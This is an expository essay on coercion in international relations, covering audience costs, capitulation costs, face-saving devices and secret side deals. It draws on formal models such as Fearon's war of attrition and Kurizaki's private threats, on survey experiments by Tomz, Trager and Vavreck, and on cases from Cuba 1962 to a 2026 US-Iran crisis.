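# Audience costs, face-saving and secret side deals when states give in to threats

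## Why being seen to give in costs more than the concession itself

Governments often use threats to get what they want from other governments, which political scientists call coercion. The state making the threat, the coercer, may threaten war, a blockade, sanctions or the loss of aid. The threatened state, the target, weighs the demand against what it would suffer by refusing. Its leader also worries about how giving in will look to people at home and abroad who can hurt him. A government may therefore refuse terms that it would accept if nobody were watching.

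### Deterrence and compellence

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished two uses of threats. Deterrence aims to stop a target from acting, while compellence aims to make the target do something or undo something it has already done. In his example, a driver who parks across a road deters an oncoming driver just by staying there, which leaves the oncoming driver to decide whether to crash. An oncoming driver who wants to make the parked car move has a harder job, because he must be going so fast that only the parked driver can prevent the collision.

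A compellent threat, which demands that the target act, needs a deadline or the target will keep delaying, while a deterrent threat can stand indefinitely. The demand is also harder to define, because "go back" leaves open how far, whereas "stop where you are" is clear. The coercer must also assure the target that if it complies, it will face neither punishment nor further demands. Under deterrence, the target can see that this assurance holds each day it stays put and isn't attacked, but under compellence it has to start pulling back before it can find out whether the coercer will demand more.

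Giving in to a compellent threat is more visible than giving in to a deterrent one. A state that gives in to a deterrent threat does nothing, and it could have many reasons for that. In Schelling's example, China never had to admit that American threats kept it away from Quemoy, a small island off its coast that the Nationalist government on Taiwan held. Soviet leaders could go on insisting that they had never meant to invade Western Europe. A compellent threat demands a visible act, and when that act comes soon after the threat, everyone connects the two. In October 1962, after President Kennedy had gone on television and sent the navy to surround Cuba, Soviet leaders could not claim that they had been about to take their missiles out anyway.

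The same act can thus do a state little harm or a great deal, depending on what came before it. When Fidel Castro cut off the water to the American naval base at Guantánamo, leaving would have been an open act of submission. Schelling pointed out that the Americans could have left without embarrassment if an earthquake had dried up the supply. Quemoy is the purest case. Secretary of State Dulles used to say that the United States had no vital interest in the island but could not let itself be forced to evacuate it, and Schelling thought that almost everyone in America would have been relieved to see it sink into the sea. If he was right, the United States would have been better off without the island, and the only harm in leaving would have come from how it looked.

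A leader complies with a threat only if *v* + *k* < *w*, where *v* is the value of what the coercer demands, *k* is the political damage from visibly handing it over, and *w* is the harm the leader expects from refusing. A bigger threat raises *w*, but it can also raise *k*. Schelling saw this in the American bombing of North Vietnam, which gave Hanoi more reason to cut its support for the Viet Cong but also made any cut look more like surrender. If a threat adds more to *k* than to *w*, it gives the leader less reason to comply. If the leader expects more demands to follow compliance, *v* must include those too.

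### Audience cost and capitulation cost

The *k* in that sum is the capitulation cost, the political damage a target's leader suffers when others see him give in to a threat, apart from the value of what he gives up. It is easy to confuse with the audience cost, the political damage a leader suffers for making a public threat or commitment and then not carrying it out. The political scientist James Fearon built a theory of how crises unfold around audience costs in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). In the standard version, according to *Accountability of politicians in international crises and the nature of audience cost*, the leader who incurs the cost is one who backs down in a crisis he began, which makes him the coercer.

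An audience cost is a penalty leaders face for failing to do what they said they would. In *Autocratic Audience Costs*, Jessica Weeks (2008) made it a condition of the theory that the audience must think it worse to threaten and back off than to concede without having threatened at all. A capitulation cost doesn't depend on an earlier statement, so a target's leader who said nothing in public before the ultimatum may still be punished for accepting it.

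A coercer can use audience costs to tie his hands, arranging to suffer if he fails to carry out his threat so that the target has more reason to believe it. Capitulation costs, by contrast, make agreement harder, since they can lead a target to refuse terms that both sides would prefer to a war. But they can also help the target. In a model from Todd Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, coercers ask for less when they think the target has high resolve, meaning willingness to fight or bear costs rather than give way. A leader who can persuade the coercer that surrender would end his political career may therefore get a milder demand.

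A target's leader who publicly swears never to yield and then yields has both broken his word and submitted to a threat. Citizens may also disapprove of a coercer who backs down for different reasons. Some object that he broke his word (the inconsistency cost), while others object that he threatened force in the first place (the belligerence cost) and would do so whatever he did next. In *Efficient Secrecy* (2007), Shuhei Kurizaki brought the target's side into the theory with a model in which the leader who sends a threat and the leader who receives it each have a domestic audience.

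The 2026 crisis between the United States and Iran shows how hard it is to separate the cost of being seen to give in from a target's other reasons for refusing. In February the United States massed ships and aircraft near Iran and demanded that it stop enriching uranium. American officials sometimes also demanded limits on its missiles and an end to its support for allied militias. The American envoy, Steve Witkoff, said that President Trump was "curious" why Iran had not "capitulated" (RFE/RL, *Witkoff Says Trump 'Curious' Why Iran Hasn't 'Capitulated'*). Tanya Goudsouzian and Ibrahim al-Marashi (2026) answered in *For Iran's Regime, Better to Take a Beating than Capitulate* that if Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei yielded, he could lose his authority with protesters and with the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the regime. American and Israeli strikes began on 28 February, less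 than 48 hours after the last round of talks, according to Kelsey Davenport (2026) in *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*. *Caught in its Own Doctrine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that the opening strikes killed Khamenei.

Fear of looking weak may well have mattered, but the refusal alone does not prove it. Iran's leaders regarded their missiles as essential to self-defence, so *v* was already large. They also had reason to doubt any American assurance, since Trump had withdrawn in 2018 from the 2015 nuclear agreement. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group emphasised this doubt in *For Iran’s rulers, refusing US demands is a risk worth taking* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in Khaleej Times, saying that the Iranians did not believe the pressure would ease once they gave in.

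The best sign that being seen to give in does separate harm is an analyst's argument, in the Stimson Center's *Iran’s Uncertain Transition From the Streets to a Strongman*, that Khamenei could not accept a settlement that Trump presented as "Unconditional Surrender". It would have repeated the 1988 ceasefire with Iraq, which his predecessor reluctantly accepted and Khamenei remembered as a weakness. If that is correct, the same terms under another name would have done him less harm. But this reading and the others come from outsiders, and none rests on a record of what Khamenei told his colleagues.

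In *The Art of Coercion*, Reid Pauly argues that missing assurances explain many failures of coercion. He finds that strong states get their way only about a third of the time, and that the more believable their threats are, the less believable their promise to stop is. Hiding a concession or softening its wording doesn't address that problem. A concession from the coercer might help if it were hard to reverse.

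### Who can make a leader pay

The audiences Fearon lists, in a passage Weeks quotes, have very different powers. They include kings, rival ministers, Senate committees, politburos and, since the mid-nineteenth century, mass publics.

Voters can remove a leader at the next election, and until then their disapproval can embolden his opponents. Where there are no free elections, the ruling elite can sometimes remove him, and faster. The men who deposed the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 first secured the support of the KGB and majorities in the party's leading bodies. Within weeks of the Cuban missile crisis, newspapers abroad had reported domestic criticism of him for removing the missiles. However, he stayed in power for almost two more years, so the timing does not show that the concession led to his removal. In Argentina, members of the military junta removed three of their own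 presidents between 1976 and 1983.

Soldiers can stage a coup, desert or ignore orders. Goudsouzian and al-Marashi argue that Saddam Hussein stayed in Kuwait past the January 1991 deadline because withdrawing under an ultimatum risked defections and a coup from his inner circle. Captured Iraqi documents show that he knew his army could not match the coalition's.

Allies who see a leader give in to a threat can stop relying on him, even though they cannot dismiss him. Schelling recounts how Rome left its Spanish ally Saguntum for Hannibal to destroy, then asked another Spanish people, the Volciani, to join it against Carthage. The Volciani told the Romans to look for friends somewhere that had never heard of Saguntum. Rome had broken a commitment rather than surrendered to a threat, but allies who watch a leader surrender can also conclude that he is unreliable. Future rivals, including the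 present coercer, can conclude that threats work on him and make further demands.

These audiences have different information. Voters and allies mostly know what governments and journalists tell them, but Weeks observes that a dictator would struggle to hide a retreat from regime insiders even in a country without a free press. The coercer knows that it made a threat, but it cannot always tell how far the target has complied.

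### Face-saving devices

A face-saving device is any arrangement that lets a leader make a concession while lowering its political cost. The main ones are:

- Secrecy: the governments hide the threat, the concession or both from the people who would punish the leader for giving in.
- A side payment: the coercer gives the target something it values on another matter, such as money or relief from sanctions.
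- A reciprocal concession: the coercer gives up something comparable, so that the target's leader can call the result a trade.
- A vague text: the parties choose words that each government can explain to its own public in its own way.
- A third party's ruling: a court, arbitrator or international body sets the terms, and the leader obeys it instead of the coercer.
- Delay: the target complies later, when fewer people will connect the act with the threat.
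- A public justification: the leader gives a reason for the step other than fear, for example new information or the national interest.

A secret side deal is a part of a settlement that the parties agree to hide from the public, from allies or from most of their own governments. The best-known example is the American promise in 1962 to take Jupiter missiles out of Turkey, which combined secrecy with a reciprocal concession and a delay. Even so, Schelling wrote in 1966 that many people believed the missiles had been part of a bargain and that nobody had managed to dispel the idea.

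Most of these face-saving devices need the coercer's help, which the coercer may not want to give. Schelling thought Kennedy wanted the Soviet retreat to be conspicuous so that Moscow would hesitate before another such venture. In the Geneva talks of January 1991, the United States refused Iraq any concession that might have let Saddam save face. Schelling also suggested that vague demands can be "less embarrassing to comply with" because outsiders cannot tell when the target has obeyed, but the coercer may not be able to tell either.

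### The case of an AI leader, and the evidence

Suppose one state, an AI leader, gains a large enough lead in artificial intelligence to make demands of its rivals, and it tells a nuclear-armed rival to accept limits on the rival's own AI programme. Would the rival's government refuse terms it could otherwise accept because agreeing would look like surrender, and could a face-saving device change its answer?

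The evidence has to come from older disputes, and there are four kinds. The first is formal models, in which a theorist specifies what each leader wants and knows, then works out mathematically what rational leaders would do. These models can show that a private threat would succeed under certain assumptions, but not how large capitulation costs are in any real country.

Survey experimenters randomly assign people to read different versions of an invented crisis, then compare how much each group approves of the leader. Because the assignment is random, they can attribute a clear difference in approval to what the leader did in the story. But the respondents are usually ordinary citizens with nothing at stake and no power to stage a coup.

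Statistical studies of past crises examine real leaders under real pressure, but they are subject to a selection effect. Leaders avoid the crises in which backing down would hurt them most, so those cases are missing from the data. If few leaders in a dataset suffered for retreating, the penalty may be small, or it may be so large that leaders avoided any crisis where they might face it.

Declassified documents record the reasons leaders gave one another in private. They can also reveal a bargain where a scholar using only public sources would have seen a plain victory for one side. But they cover few crises, mostly old ones, and some of the men who wrote them were anxious to look firm to their colleagues.

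## What formal models say about public threats and private concessions

The condition *v* + *k* < *w* describes a leader who makes a single decision. Crises usually last for days or weeks, and the audience costs of retreating rise as they go on. Fearon built his 1994 model around that increase. He treated a crisis as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up, and worked out which side would give up and under what conditions neither would.

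### How waiting ties a leader's hands

In the model, two states want the same prize, worth *v* to each of them. At every moment, each leader can wait, back down or attack. If either attacks, there is a war and each state loses *w*, its cost of fighting minus its expected gain. If a leader backs down at time *t*, his rival takes the prize and he incurs an audience cost of *c* × *t*, where *c* is the rate at which that cost grows. Waiting does not reduce a leader's payoff unless he later backs down. Özyurt (2014), in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, restates the game in these terms and solves its simplest version, in which each leader knows everything about the other.

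War costs a leader *w* whenever it starts, while the cost of backing down rises by *c* each day. The two are equal on day *t* = *w*/*c*. After that day, called his lock-in date, he would rather fight than back down.

Suppose war would cost each side 10. The coercer's audience cost grows by 2 a day and the target's by 1 a day, so the coercer locks in on day 5 and the target on day 10. If both leaders know these numbers, the target yields at once:

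1. On day 5 the coercer will stop being willing to retreat.
2. The target, still there on day 5, could retreat at a cost of 5 or fight at a cost of 10. It would retreat.
3. A leader who is going to retreat on day 5 at a cost of 5 does better to retreat on day 0 at no cost.
4. The coercer can work this out too, so it has no reason to give way in the meantime.

The coercer gets the whole prize without a crisis because its leader would be in more trouble at home for retreating than the target's leader would. The outcome here depends on the cost of war, not the size of the prize. If a war would cost the target only 4, the target would lock in on day 4, a day before the coercer, and the coercer would have to give way.

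### What changes when leaders are unsure of each other

Real leaders do not know how much their rivals fear a war. Fearon therefore assumed that each leader knows his own cost of war but only the range in which his rival's might lie. Nobody can then predict who will yield, so the crisis may last for some time and may end in war.

There is a last day on which anyone backs down. A leader whose cost of war is lower than the audience cost of backing down on that day never backs down, and a leader whose cost of war is higher backs down at some point before it. In an invented example, the prize is worth 5, each side's cost of war is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20, and audience costs rise by 2 a day for the coercer and 1 a day for the target. The last day is then day 5. The audience costs of retreating that day would be 10 for the coercer and 5 for the target, so half of all possible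 coercers and a quarter of all possible targets would never retreat.

In this example, the target yields immediately with a probability of 25%, and the coercer never yields immediately. If the target doesn't yield immediately, the coercer raises its estimate of the probability that the target will never yield from 25% to 33%. If both are still waiting on day 2, that estimate is 60%, and the target's estimate that the coercer will never yield has risen from 50% to 70%. If both are still waiting on day 5, each is certain that the other will never yield. In one case out of eight, neither leader would ever yield, and they fight.

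Fearon's claim that audience costs let leaders learn each other's true preferences depends on those costs rising as a public confrontation continues. A leader who does not want a war can easily make threats, but staying in the confrontation is harder for him, because each day raises the audience costs of the retreat he will eventually have to make. However, by the time each side is sure that the other would rather fight than retreat, it too would rather fight.

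In Fearon's account, measures of military strength and interests that everyone can observe have no direct effect once a crisis has begun, because leaders already considered them when deciding whether to enter it. Fearon also finds that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. He gives a democracy as an example, and suggests that democracies can signal their intentions more clearly than authoritarian states.

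For a target, though, this version of the model leaves out an important capitulation cost. Backing down on day 0 costs nothing, so a leader who accepts an ultimatum straight away loses the prize but suffers no political damage. In an extension, Özyurt lets the cost of backing down start at some level *d* instead of at zero, so that on day *t* it equals *d* + *c* × *t*. He suggests that *d* might stand for money already spent on something like mobilising troops, but it can also represent the damage from giving in to a public ultimatum, because that damage is there from the moment the ultimatum becomes public.

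With a starting cost *d*, a leader locks in on day (*w* − *d*)/*c*. In the earlier case where both leaders know everything, a target with a starting cost of 6 locks in on day 4, before the coercer, so the coercer must give way. If the starting cost is above 10, the target prefers war from the first moment. A coercer who uses a public threat to tie his own hands may therefore tie the target's hands more tightly, and if he does not know *d*, he may find this out only when the target refuses.

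### When a faster-growing audience cost does harm

In Fearon's model, a leader who is more sensitive to audience costs always has better prospects going into a crisis. Özyurt shows that this result depends on how uncertainty is modeled. He keeps the structure of the game but assumes that each leader is resolved with probability *z* and otherwise flexible. A resolved leader never backs down, whatever the stakes, perhaps because he is sure that politicians at home would never ratify a retreat. A flexible leader retreats if that is best for him, but he may also pretend to be resolved in the hope that his rival gives up.

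A flexible leader will hold out for another day only if the other side is likely enough to give in that day. The faster his own audience cost grows, the more likely that has to be. In the model's equilibrium, where neither leader would gain by changing only his own strategy, the rate at which a state gives in therefore depends on its *rival's* audience cost. If that cost grows at rate *c*, the state gives in at a rate of *c*/(*v* + *c* × *t*).

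With the earlier numbers and a prize of 5, the formula implies that the target gives in at a rate of 0.4 a day at the start of the crisis, because the coercer's cost grows by 2 a day. The coercer gives in at a rate of only 0.2 a day. If the target has not given in after two days, that is strong evidence that it never will, since a flexible target would probably have given in by then. Two days of persistence by the coercer are weaker evidence that it will never give in. The state whose cost grows more slowly therefore gains a reputation for resolve faster.

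Which state ends up with the advantage depends on a simple comparison. The state whose audience cost grows faster has the advantage if and only if

*v*/*w* > *z*/(1 − *z*).

The left side is the value of the prize divided by the cost of war, and the right side is the odds that a leader is resolved. With a prize of 5 and a war cost of 10, the left side is one half, and the two sides are equal when *z* is one third.

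If *z* is 20%, the outcome is much as Fearon described. The target has a 40% chance of giving in at once, and the crisis lasts at most five days. If *z* is 50%, the advantage switches to the target. The coercer now has a 25% chance of giving in at once, the target never gives in at once, and every flexible leader has backed down within two and a half days. The coercer's sensitive public has made its position worse, because its costs would mount while it waited for an opponent who may well be unable to retreat.

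The extension with a starting cost refines this result. When two leaders' costs grow at the same rate, the one whose costs start higher always has the advantage, but rapid growth can hurt a leader. Özyurt suggests that a free press might produce rapid growth, since it quickly turns each new step in a crisis into political pressure. A later paper, *Building Reputation in a War of Attrition Game*, adds an opening stage in which each side chooses how fast its costs will grow. A leader gains by softening his tone when conditions favour a soft one, but gains nothing by making it even harsher when they favour a harsh one.

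Özyurt suggests this is one reason leaders commit themselves publicly only sometimes. President Bush made explicit threats against Iraq in 1990, but he and President Clinton were vague about Bosnia. Britain was mild towards Iran in the Abadan oil crisis of 1951 and stern with Argentina over the Falklands in 1982. These cases fit the model but are a weak test of it, because the two British crises were thirty years apart and had little in common, and nobody measured *z* in either.

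A coercer should be most wary of a long public confrontation when it thinks the target's leader probably cannot give in, which is also when the capitulation cost is likely to be high.

### Two leaders who both commit in public

If publicity can strengthen a bargaining position, each side has a reason to use it, whatever the other does. In *Pre-negotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining*, Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar (2005) studied negotiators who can publicly tell their constituents what they intend to get, and who lose support at home if they get less. A negotiator who does this alone gains leverage. When both can do it and would lose similar support by falling short, they make high demands that no agreement can jointly satisfy, and both end up worse off than if neither had made an announcement.

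A small invented example reproduces the problem. Two governments have 10 units to divide. A leader who announces a demand and gets less loses half a unit for each unit he falls short. The standard formula for dividing a gain between equally placed bargainers then gives these results:

| Who announces a demand of 6 | How they divide the 10 units | What each leader ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
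| Only one | 6 for him, 4 for the other | 6 and 4 |
| Both | 5 and 5 | 4.5 and 4.5 |

If the other leader stays quiet, making an announcement raises a leader's payoff from 5 to 6. If the other leader makes one, doing the same raises it from 4 to 4.5. Each leader therefore makes an announcement and gets 4.5, though both would have gotten 5 by staying quiet. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

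Leventoğlu and Tarar see this as a reason for secret negotiations. If neither side can speak to its public until the deal is done, neither can make the damaging announcement. In their model, however, the negotiators are dividing a benefit, and neither side threatens to attack. The argument applies to a coercive crisis only to the extent that both leaders can make promises at home. A target's leader often can, and a promise never to yield to threats is one of the easiest to make.

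### Kurizaki's private threats

The usual conclusion from audience-cost models was that a state serious about coercion has to make its threats publicly, because a leader can withdraw a private threat without anyone noticing. Kurizaki accepts that private threats are less believable, but argues that publicity also makes it harder for the target to give in. In his model, a private threat of limited credibility can be just as compelling as a fully credible public one. He illustrates this with the Alaska boundary dispute of 1903.

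This example uses invented numbers, not Kurizaki's, to show the arithmetic. The target values what the coercer demands at 6. Giving in publicly adds a capitulation cost of 5, and war would leave the target 10 worse off.

If the coercer makes the threat in public, he cannot back down, and the target believes him completely. The target will lose 10 if it refuses but 6 + 5 = 11 if it complies, so it refuses. It then loses more in the war than the demand itself was worth.

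Suppose the coercer instead delivers the same threat privately, and the target thinks there is a 70% chance that he means it. The target's expected loss from refusing falls from 10 to 7. Its loss from complying falls further, from 11 to 6, because nobody will see compliance as a surrender. The target now complies because it loses less that way than by refusing.

A private threat does not always work better than a public one, as a few variations on the example show. In each, the threatened state still loses 6 by complying and 10 if there is a war. The figures in brackets compare its loss from complying with its expected loss from refusing.

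| Capitulation cost | Belief in the private threat | Target's answer to a public threat | Target's answer to a private threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70% | Refuses (11 against 10) | Complies (6 against 7) |
| 5 | 50% | Refuses (11 against 10) | Refuses (6 against 5) |
| 3 | 70% | Complies (9 against 10) | Complies (6 against 7) |
| 3 | 50% | Complies (9 against 10) | Refuses (6 against 5) |

Secrecy leads to compliance instead of war only in the top row, where the target would suffer badly from being seen to give in and already partly believes the coercer. In the bottom row, secrecy is a mistake because the target's leader could have survived a public concession but would have made one only in response to a public threat.

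Secrecy also helps the coercer if the target refuses, because a leader who was bluffing can drop a private threat without having to choose between war and the audience cost of backing down from a public one. But the target doubts a private threat because the leader can drop it so easily.

Both threats and concessions can be private, but many concessions are impossible to hide. Satellites can detect an army withdrawing, and workers will notice if a government closes a large factory. The leader may still be safe if the threat stays secret, because he can present the concession as his own decision to people who never knew of the threat.

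### Why a private threat is believable at all

The 70% in the example was an assumption, and it is not obvious where such a belief could come from. If coercers lose nothing by bluffing in private, all of them might as well try it, including those who would never fight, and the target would learn nothing from a threat.

Suppose that 40 of 100 possible coercers would really go to war if refused, and that the target would lose 10 in a war and 6 by conceding. If all 100 would send the same private threat, a target that receives it sees a 40% chance that it is serious, expects to lose 4 by refusing, and so refuses. The threat works only if the target thinks the chance is above 60%. This requires that no more than 26 of the 60 bluffers send it, so at least 34 need some reason to keep quiet.

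In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), Robert Trager explains how private threats can reveal resolve. A state that receives a threat changes its view of the sender's intentions and treats the sender differently from then on, perhaps by arming itself or seeking allies against it. A government that cares little about the issue will not want to risk this reaction, so governments that do make threats are more resolved on average. This holds for private threats as much as for public ones, because the target hears both. Trager assumes only that states' policies respond to what they believe about one another's intentions.

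This reason is weaker for a coercer whose target already treats it as an enemy. If the target is arming as fast as it can, one more threat will not make it arm much faster, so a bluff again has almost no downside.

### What happens if the secret gets out

Secrecy protects a leader only from people who never learn what he did, or who learn it too late to punish him. To add leaks to the example, which had none, let *q* be the probability that the surrender becomes public while it can still hurt the leader. Complying then costs him 6 + 5*q* on average. Refusing a private threat that he thinks is 70% likely to be carried out has an expected cost of 7, so he complies only if *q* is below 20%.

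Exposure may also cost him more than an open concession would have, because he must then explain the cover-up too. If exposure costs 10, the limit on *q* drops to 10%. A more believable threat raises the limit. If the leader is 90% sure the threat will be carried out, and exposure again costs 5, refusing costs 9 and he complies as long as *q* is below 60%. A coercer with a strong reputation for carrying out its threats can therefore win a secret concession even when the secret is fairly likely to leak.

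The coercer's leader may leak a secret concession to get credit for a victory, and officials on the target's side who opposed it may leak it to stop it before it takes effect. An event report from Tufts University on American attempts since late 2024 to settle the war between Russia and Ukraine says that relying too much on secrecy can invite strategic leaks, which may be false. A false leak could lead the public to punish a leader for a surrender he never agreed to. The report also warns that if secrecy lasts too long, people at home feel blindsided by the terms and may not ratify them. A concession cannot stay secret if it needs a vote in parliament, as many treaties do.

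### Whether the target can trust a secret promise

If the coercer's side of the bargain is secret, the target cannot publicly hold the coercer to it. On the standard view, the coercer's promise is then cheap talk: a coercer that planned to break the promise could make it just as easily, so making it is not evidence that the coercer will keep it.

Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors*, argues that secrecy can itself make a promise credible. A leader with strong opponents at home takes a risk by secretly promising something to an enemy, who could reveal the promise and let those opponents punish him. Yarhi-Milo adds that the secret may also come out without either side choosing to reveal it. The enemy can infer that a leader who only meant to deceive would be unlikely to take these risks. She examines Richard Nixon's secret assurances to China's leaders in 1972 and the secret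 talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization that led to the Oslo I Accord in 1993.

On this theory, leaders with dangerous critics at home are best able to make believable secret promises. Leaders who face no serious opposition have little to fear from exposure, so their secret promises are less believable. This is a problem for powerful autocrats and perhaps for very popular presidents. The evidence is also limited, because both sets of talks went well enough to become famous, and secret assurances that the other side did not believe would have left less of a trace.

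Coercion adds a complication that these two cases do not really test. A leader who has secretly given in to a threat cannot expose the coercer's promise without exposing his own surrender. In the invented example, the target's leader loses 5 if he capitulates publicly. If the coercer breaks his word and makes a new demand worth 8, the leader may reveal everything in the hope of stopping it. If the new demand is worth only 3, he will probably keep quiet and give in again. A secret bargain in which both leaders have something to hide may therefore protect the target against one large betrayal but not against a series of small ones.

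Secrecy also affects trust when states hide plans instead of deals. In *Costly Concealment*, Yoder and Spaniel (2022) consider whether a state's cooperative behavior should reassure its rival. A hostile government can also behave cooperatively, but many of its officials need to talk to one another to plan its hostile policy, and outsiders may notice. The government can lower this risk by monitoring its officials and restricting what they tell each other, but it then plans and carries out the policy less well. If concealment is difficult enough, a state that shows no sign of hostile planning probably isn't doing any. Yoder and Spaniel illustrate the argument with Germany's reassurances in the July 1914 crisis.

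These two arguments conflict when a target wants to hide its surrender. The target needs a coercer whose officials keep secrets, but the better they are at keeping secrets, the less the target can infer from seeing no plans for a further demand. A government that leaks constantly is easier to trust about its intentions but less able to keep a side deal secret. A coercer might avoid this problem if it could limit knowledge of one small bargain to a few people while leaving the rest of its policy-making open to view.

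### Why a rational public would punish its leader

These models assume that somebody will punish a leader who backs down. In Fearon's game, the audience is not a player, and its punishment is represented only by a number, *c*. Kenneth Schultz, who did much to develop the theory, pointed out in 1999 that bluffing is sometimes the best strategy, so it isn't clear why voters should dismiss a leader whose bluff failed.

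Theorists have offered several explanations for why voters would punish a leader who backs down. Fearon suggested that such a leader has damaged the nation's honour. Alastair Smith proposed in 1998 that retreat reveals incompetence, because an able leader could have carried out the threat. On that account, voters replace the leader because they now think he is bad at the job, not to punish the retreat itself. Alexandra Guisinger and Smith argued in 2002 that a country benefits when other governments believe what its leader says. If he is caught bluffing, they stop believing him, and voters can recover some of that credibility by choosing someone else.

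Fearon also argued that if citizens could commit beforehand to a rule for rewarding and dismissing leaders, they would want to punish anyone who escalated a crisis and then retreated, because the rule would make their leader's threats more believable. Voters do have good reason to treat a leader who threatens and retreats worse than one who left the matter alone, since otherwise leaders with a weak case would start crises hoping to gain something. They have less reason to treat a leader who retreats worse than one who went to war. Leaders seldom bear the full burden of fighting, so they may already be too willing to fight, and voters might do better to reward the one who settles.

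The argument from incentives also applies to the target of a threat. If its public removes any leader who gives in, coercers may make milder demands, as in Sechser's model. But if a coercer makes a harsh demand anyway, the leader must choose between war and losing office, even when the public would rather concede. The public would then be better off forgiving him, but if coercers expect forgiveness, the rule no longer discourages harsh demands.

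A secret side deal offers a way out of that trap, because the leader can avoid war while the public still looks unforgiving. But it also means that voters see only part of the settlement they are judging. They cannot tell whether their leader hid a sensible concession or a bad one, which gives them a reason to punish a hidden concession more heavily than an open one if they discover it.

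## Survey experiments on leaders who abandon a threat

Voters may have good reason to punish a leader who backs down, but researchers still need evidence that they do. The historical record is a poor source because the selection effect keeps out the retreats that would damage leaders most. The political scientist Michael Tomz got round this problem by inventing a crisis and choosing at random how the president in it behaved.

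### Tomz's experiment

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, presented the first direct evidence of audience costs, from experiments he ran within opinion surveys. He describes one in detail in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (2009). In 2004, a nationally representative sample of 1,127 American adults read about a country that had sent its military to take over a neighbour. Half read that the president stayed out of it, and the other half read that he threatened to use force and then did nothing. The invader succeeded in both versions, so respondents had no worse outcome to hold against either president.

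Tomz also randomly varied the attacker's military strength, motives and political system, and whether the invasion would harm American safety and prosperity. This kept any one detail from driving the result.

Among people who read that the president made no threat and stayed out, 33% disapproved of how he handled the situation. Among those who read that he made a threat and then didn't carry it out, 49% disapproved. The audience cost is the difference, 16 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 10 to 22. The 49% alone would overstate the cost, because many people disapproved of staying out even when the president had made no threat.

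Tomz found that the president lost more support the further he escalated before backing down, but Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that this increase appeared only once fighting had begun. A president who added a show of force to his verbal threat and then backed down lost no more support than one who had only spoken. Fearon's model requires costs to rise with escalation before any fighting, so his account of how crises unfold would be hard to sustain if presidents could raise the cost only by starting to fight.

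### How the wording of a threat changes the cost

Trager and Vavreck suspected that presidents could increase audience costs with words alone. In late 2006 they gave 10,400 Americans a story in which a foreign government massed troops on a smaller country's border and later invaded, while the United States did nothing. Approval was 40% when the president had said from the start that the United States would stay out, 25% when he had said that it would "not tolerate" an invasion, and 16% when he had said that the American military would protect the smaller country.

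A president could raise his audience cost from 15 points to 24 before any shooting started by making a more specific threat. Trager and Vavreck contrast two statements. In 1990, President Bush said that Iraq's aggression against Kuwait "will not stand", which left open what he would do about it. In 1962, President Kennedy announced on television that the navy would turn back ships carrying offensive weapons to Cuba. Trager and Vavreck expect that Kennedy would have faced a higher audience cost for going back on his word, but this can't be tested because both presidents kept theirs.

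In this story the president was trying to deter an invasion, whereas in Tomz's the invasion was already under way and the president was trying to compel the invader to change course. Americans disapproved of the empty threat in both cases.

In October 2008 Trager and Vavreck ran a second experiment, with 2,500 people, that covered every way the crisis could end. Approval was highest when the foreign government gave in. If the United States fought and won, 55% approved, and if it fought for a year and failed, 40% did. If the president stayed out, 35% approved, but only 24% did if he had first promised to protect the smaller country. More than 4,000 American soldiers died in each of the two wars, yet a president who had made the promise got higher approval for fighting and failing than for breaking it.

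This is close to the lock-in in Fearon's model. It also shows how dangerous tying hands can be, because the president's incentive to fight doesn't depend on his chances of winning. However, these respondents learned of the 4,000 deaths in a single sentence. A public that had followed a failing war in the news for a year might be less forgiving.

The president's party made no difference to the basic penalty for an empty threat, but it did affect how people judged war and peace. After a lost war, 53% disapproved of a Republican president and only 34% of a Democratic one. Among independents, 65% disapproved of a Democrat who stayed out and only 23% of a Republican who did the same, although only 47 independents read that version. Trager and Vavreck attribute this to the parties' reputations, arguing that voters see Democrats as reluctant to fight and so assume that a Democrat who goes to war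 had to, while they assume that a Republican who keeps the peace did so because war would have been a mistake.

The opposition's reaction had no overall effect on approval, but it mattered when it was surprising. Support from Republicans in Congress added 9 points to the approval of a Democratic president who stayed out, while Democratic support for a Republican who stayed out added only 2. A president with a reputation as a hawk therefore loses less approval than a dove does by staying out of a crisis, but he has no such advantage if he makes a threat and then drops it.

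### Broken promises and dislike of threats

The standard experiment compares a president who threatens force and then backs down with one who stays out. Kertzer and Brutger (2016) objected in *Decomposing Audience Costs* that this comparison combines disapproval of threatening force at all (the belligerence cost) with disapproval of breaking one's word (the inconsistency cost).

Only the inconsistency cost commits a leader to carrying out a threat. A voter who objects to threats turns against the leader as soon as the leader makes one, and carrying it out won't win that voter back. The lost approval therefore gives the leader no reason to fight and the target no reason to believe he will.

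Kertzer and Brutger separated the belligerence cost from the inconsistency cost by adding a third version of the story, in which the president made the threat and then sent troops. The invader ended up with the same amount of territory in every version. In an invented example, 50% approve of staying out, 44% of threatening and then fighting, and 30% of threatening and then backing down. The audience cost is the 20-point gap between staying out and backing down. Of those 20 points, 6 are the belligerence cost (the gap between staying out and fighting) and 14 are the inconsistency cost (the gap between fighting and backing down).

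They concluded that both costs are real, that earlier experiments may have overstated how much people care about inconsistency, and that the relative size of the two costs depends on the audience. Doves punish a leader for making a threat, while hawks reward him for it. The standard comparison therefore makes the inconsistency cost look bigger than it is among doves. Among hawks, it makes that cost look smaller, because the reward for making the threat hides part of the penalty for backing down.

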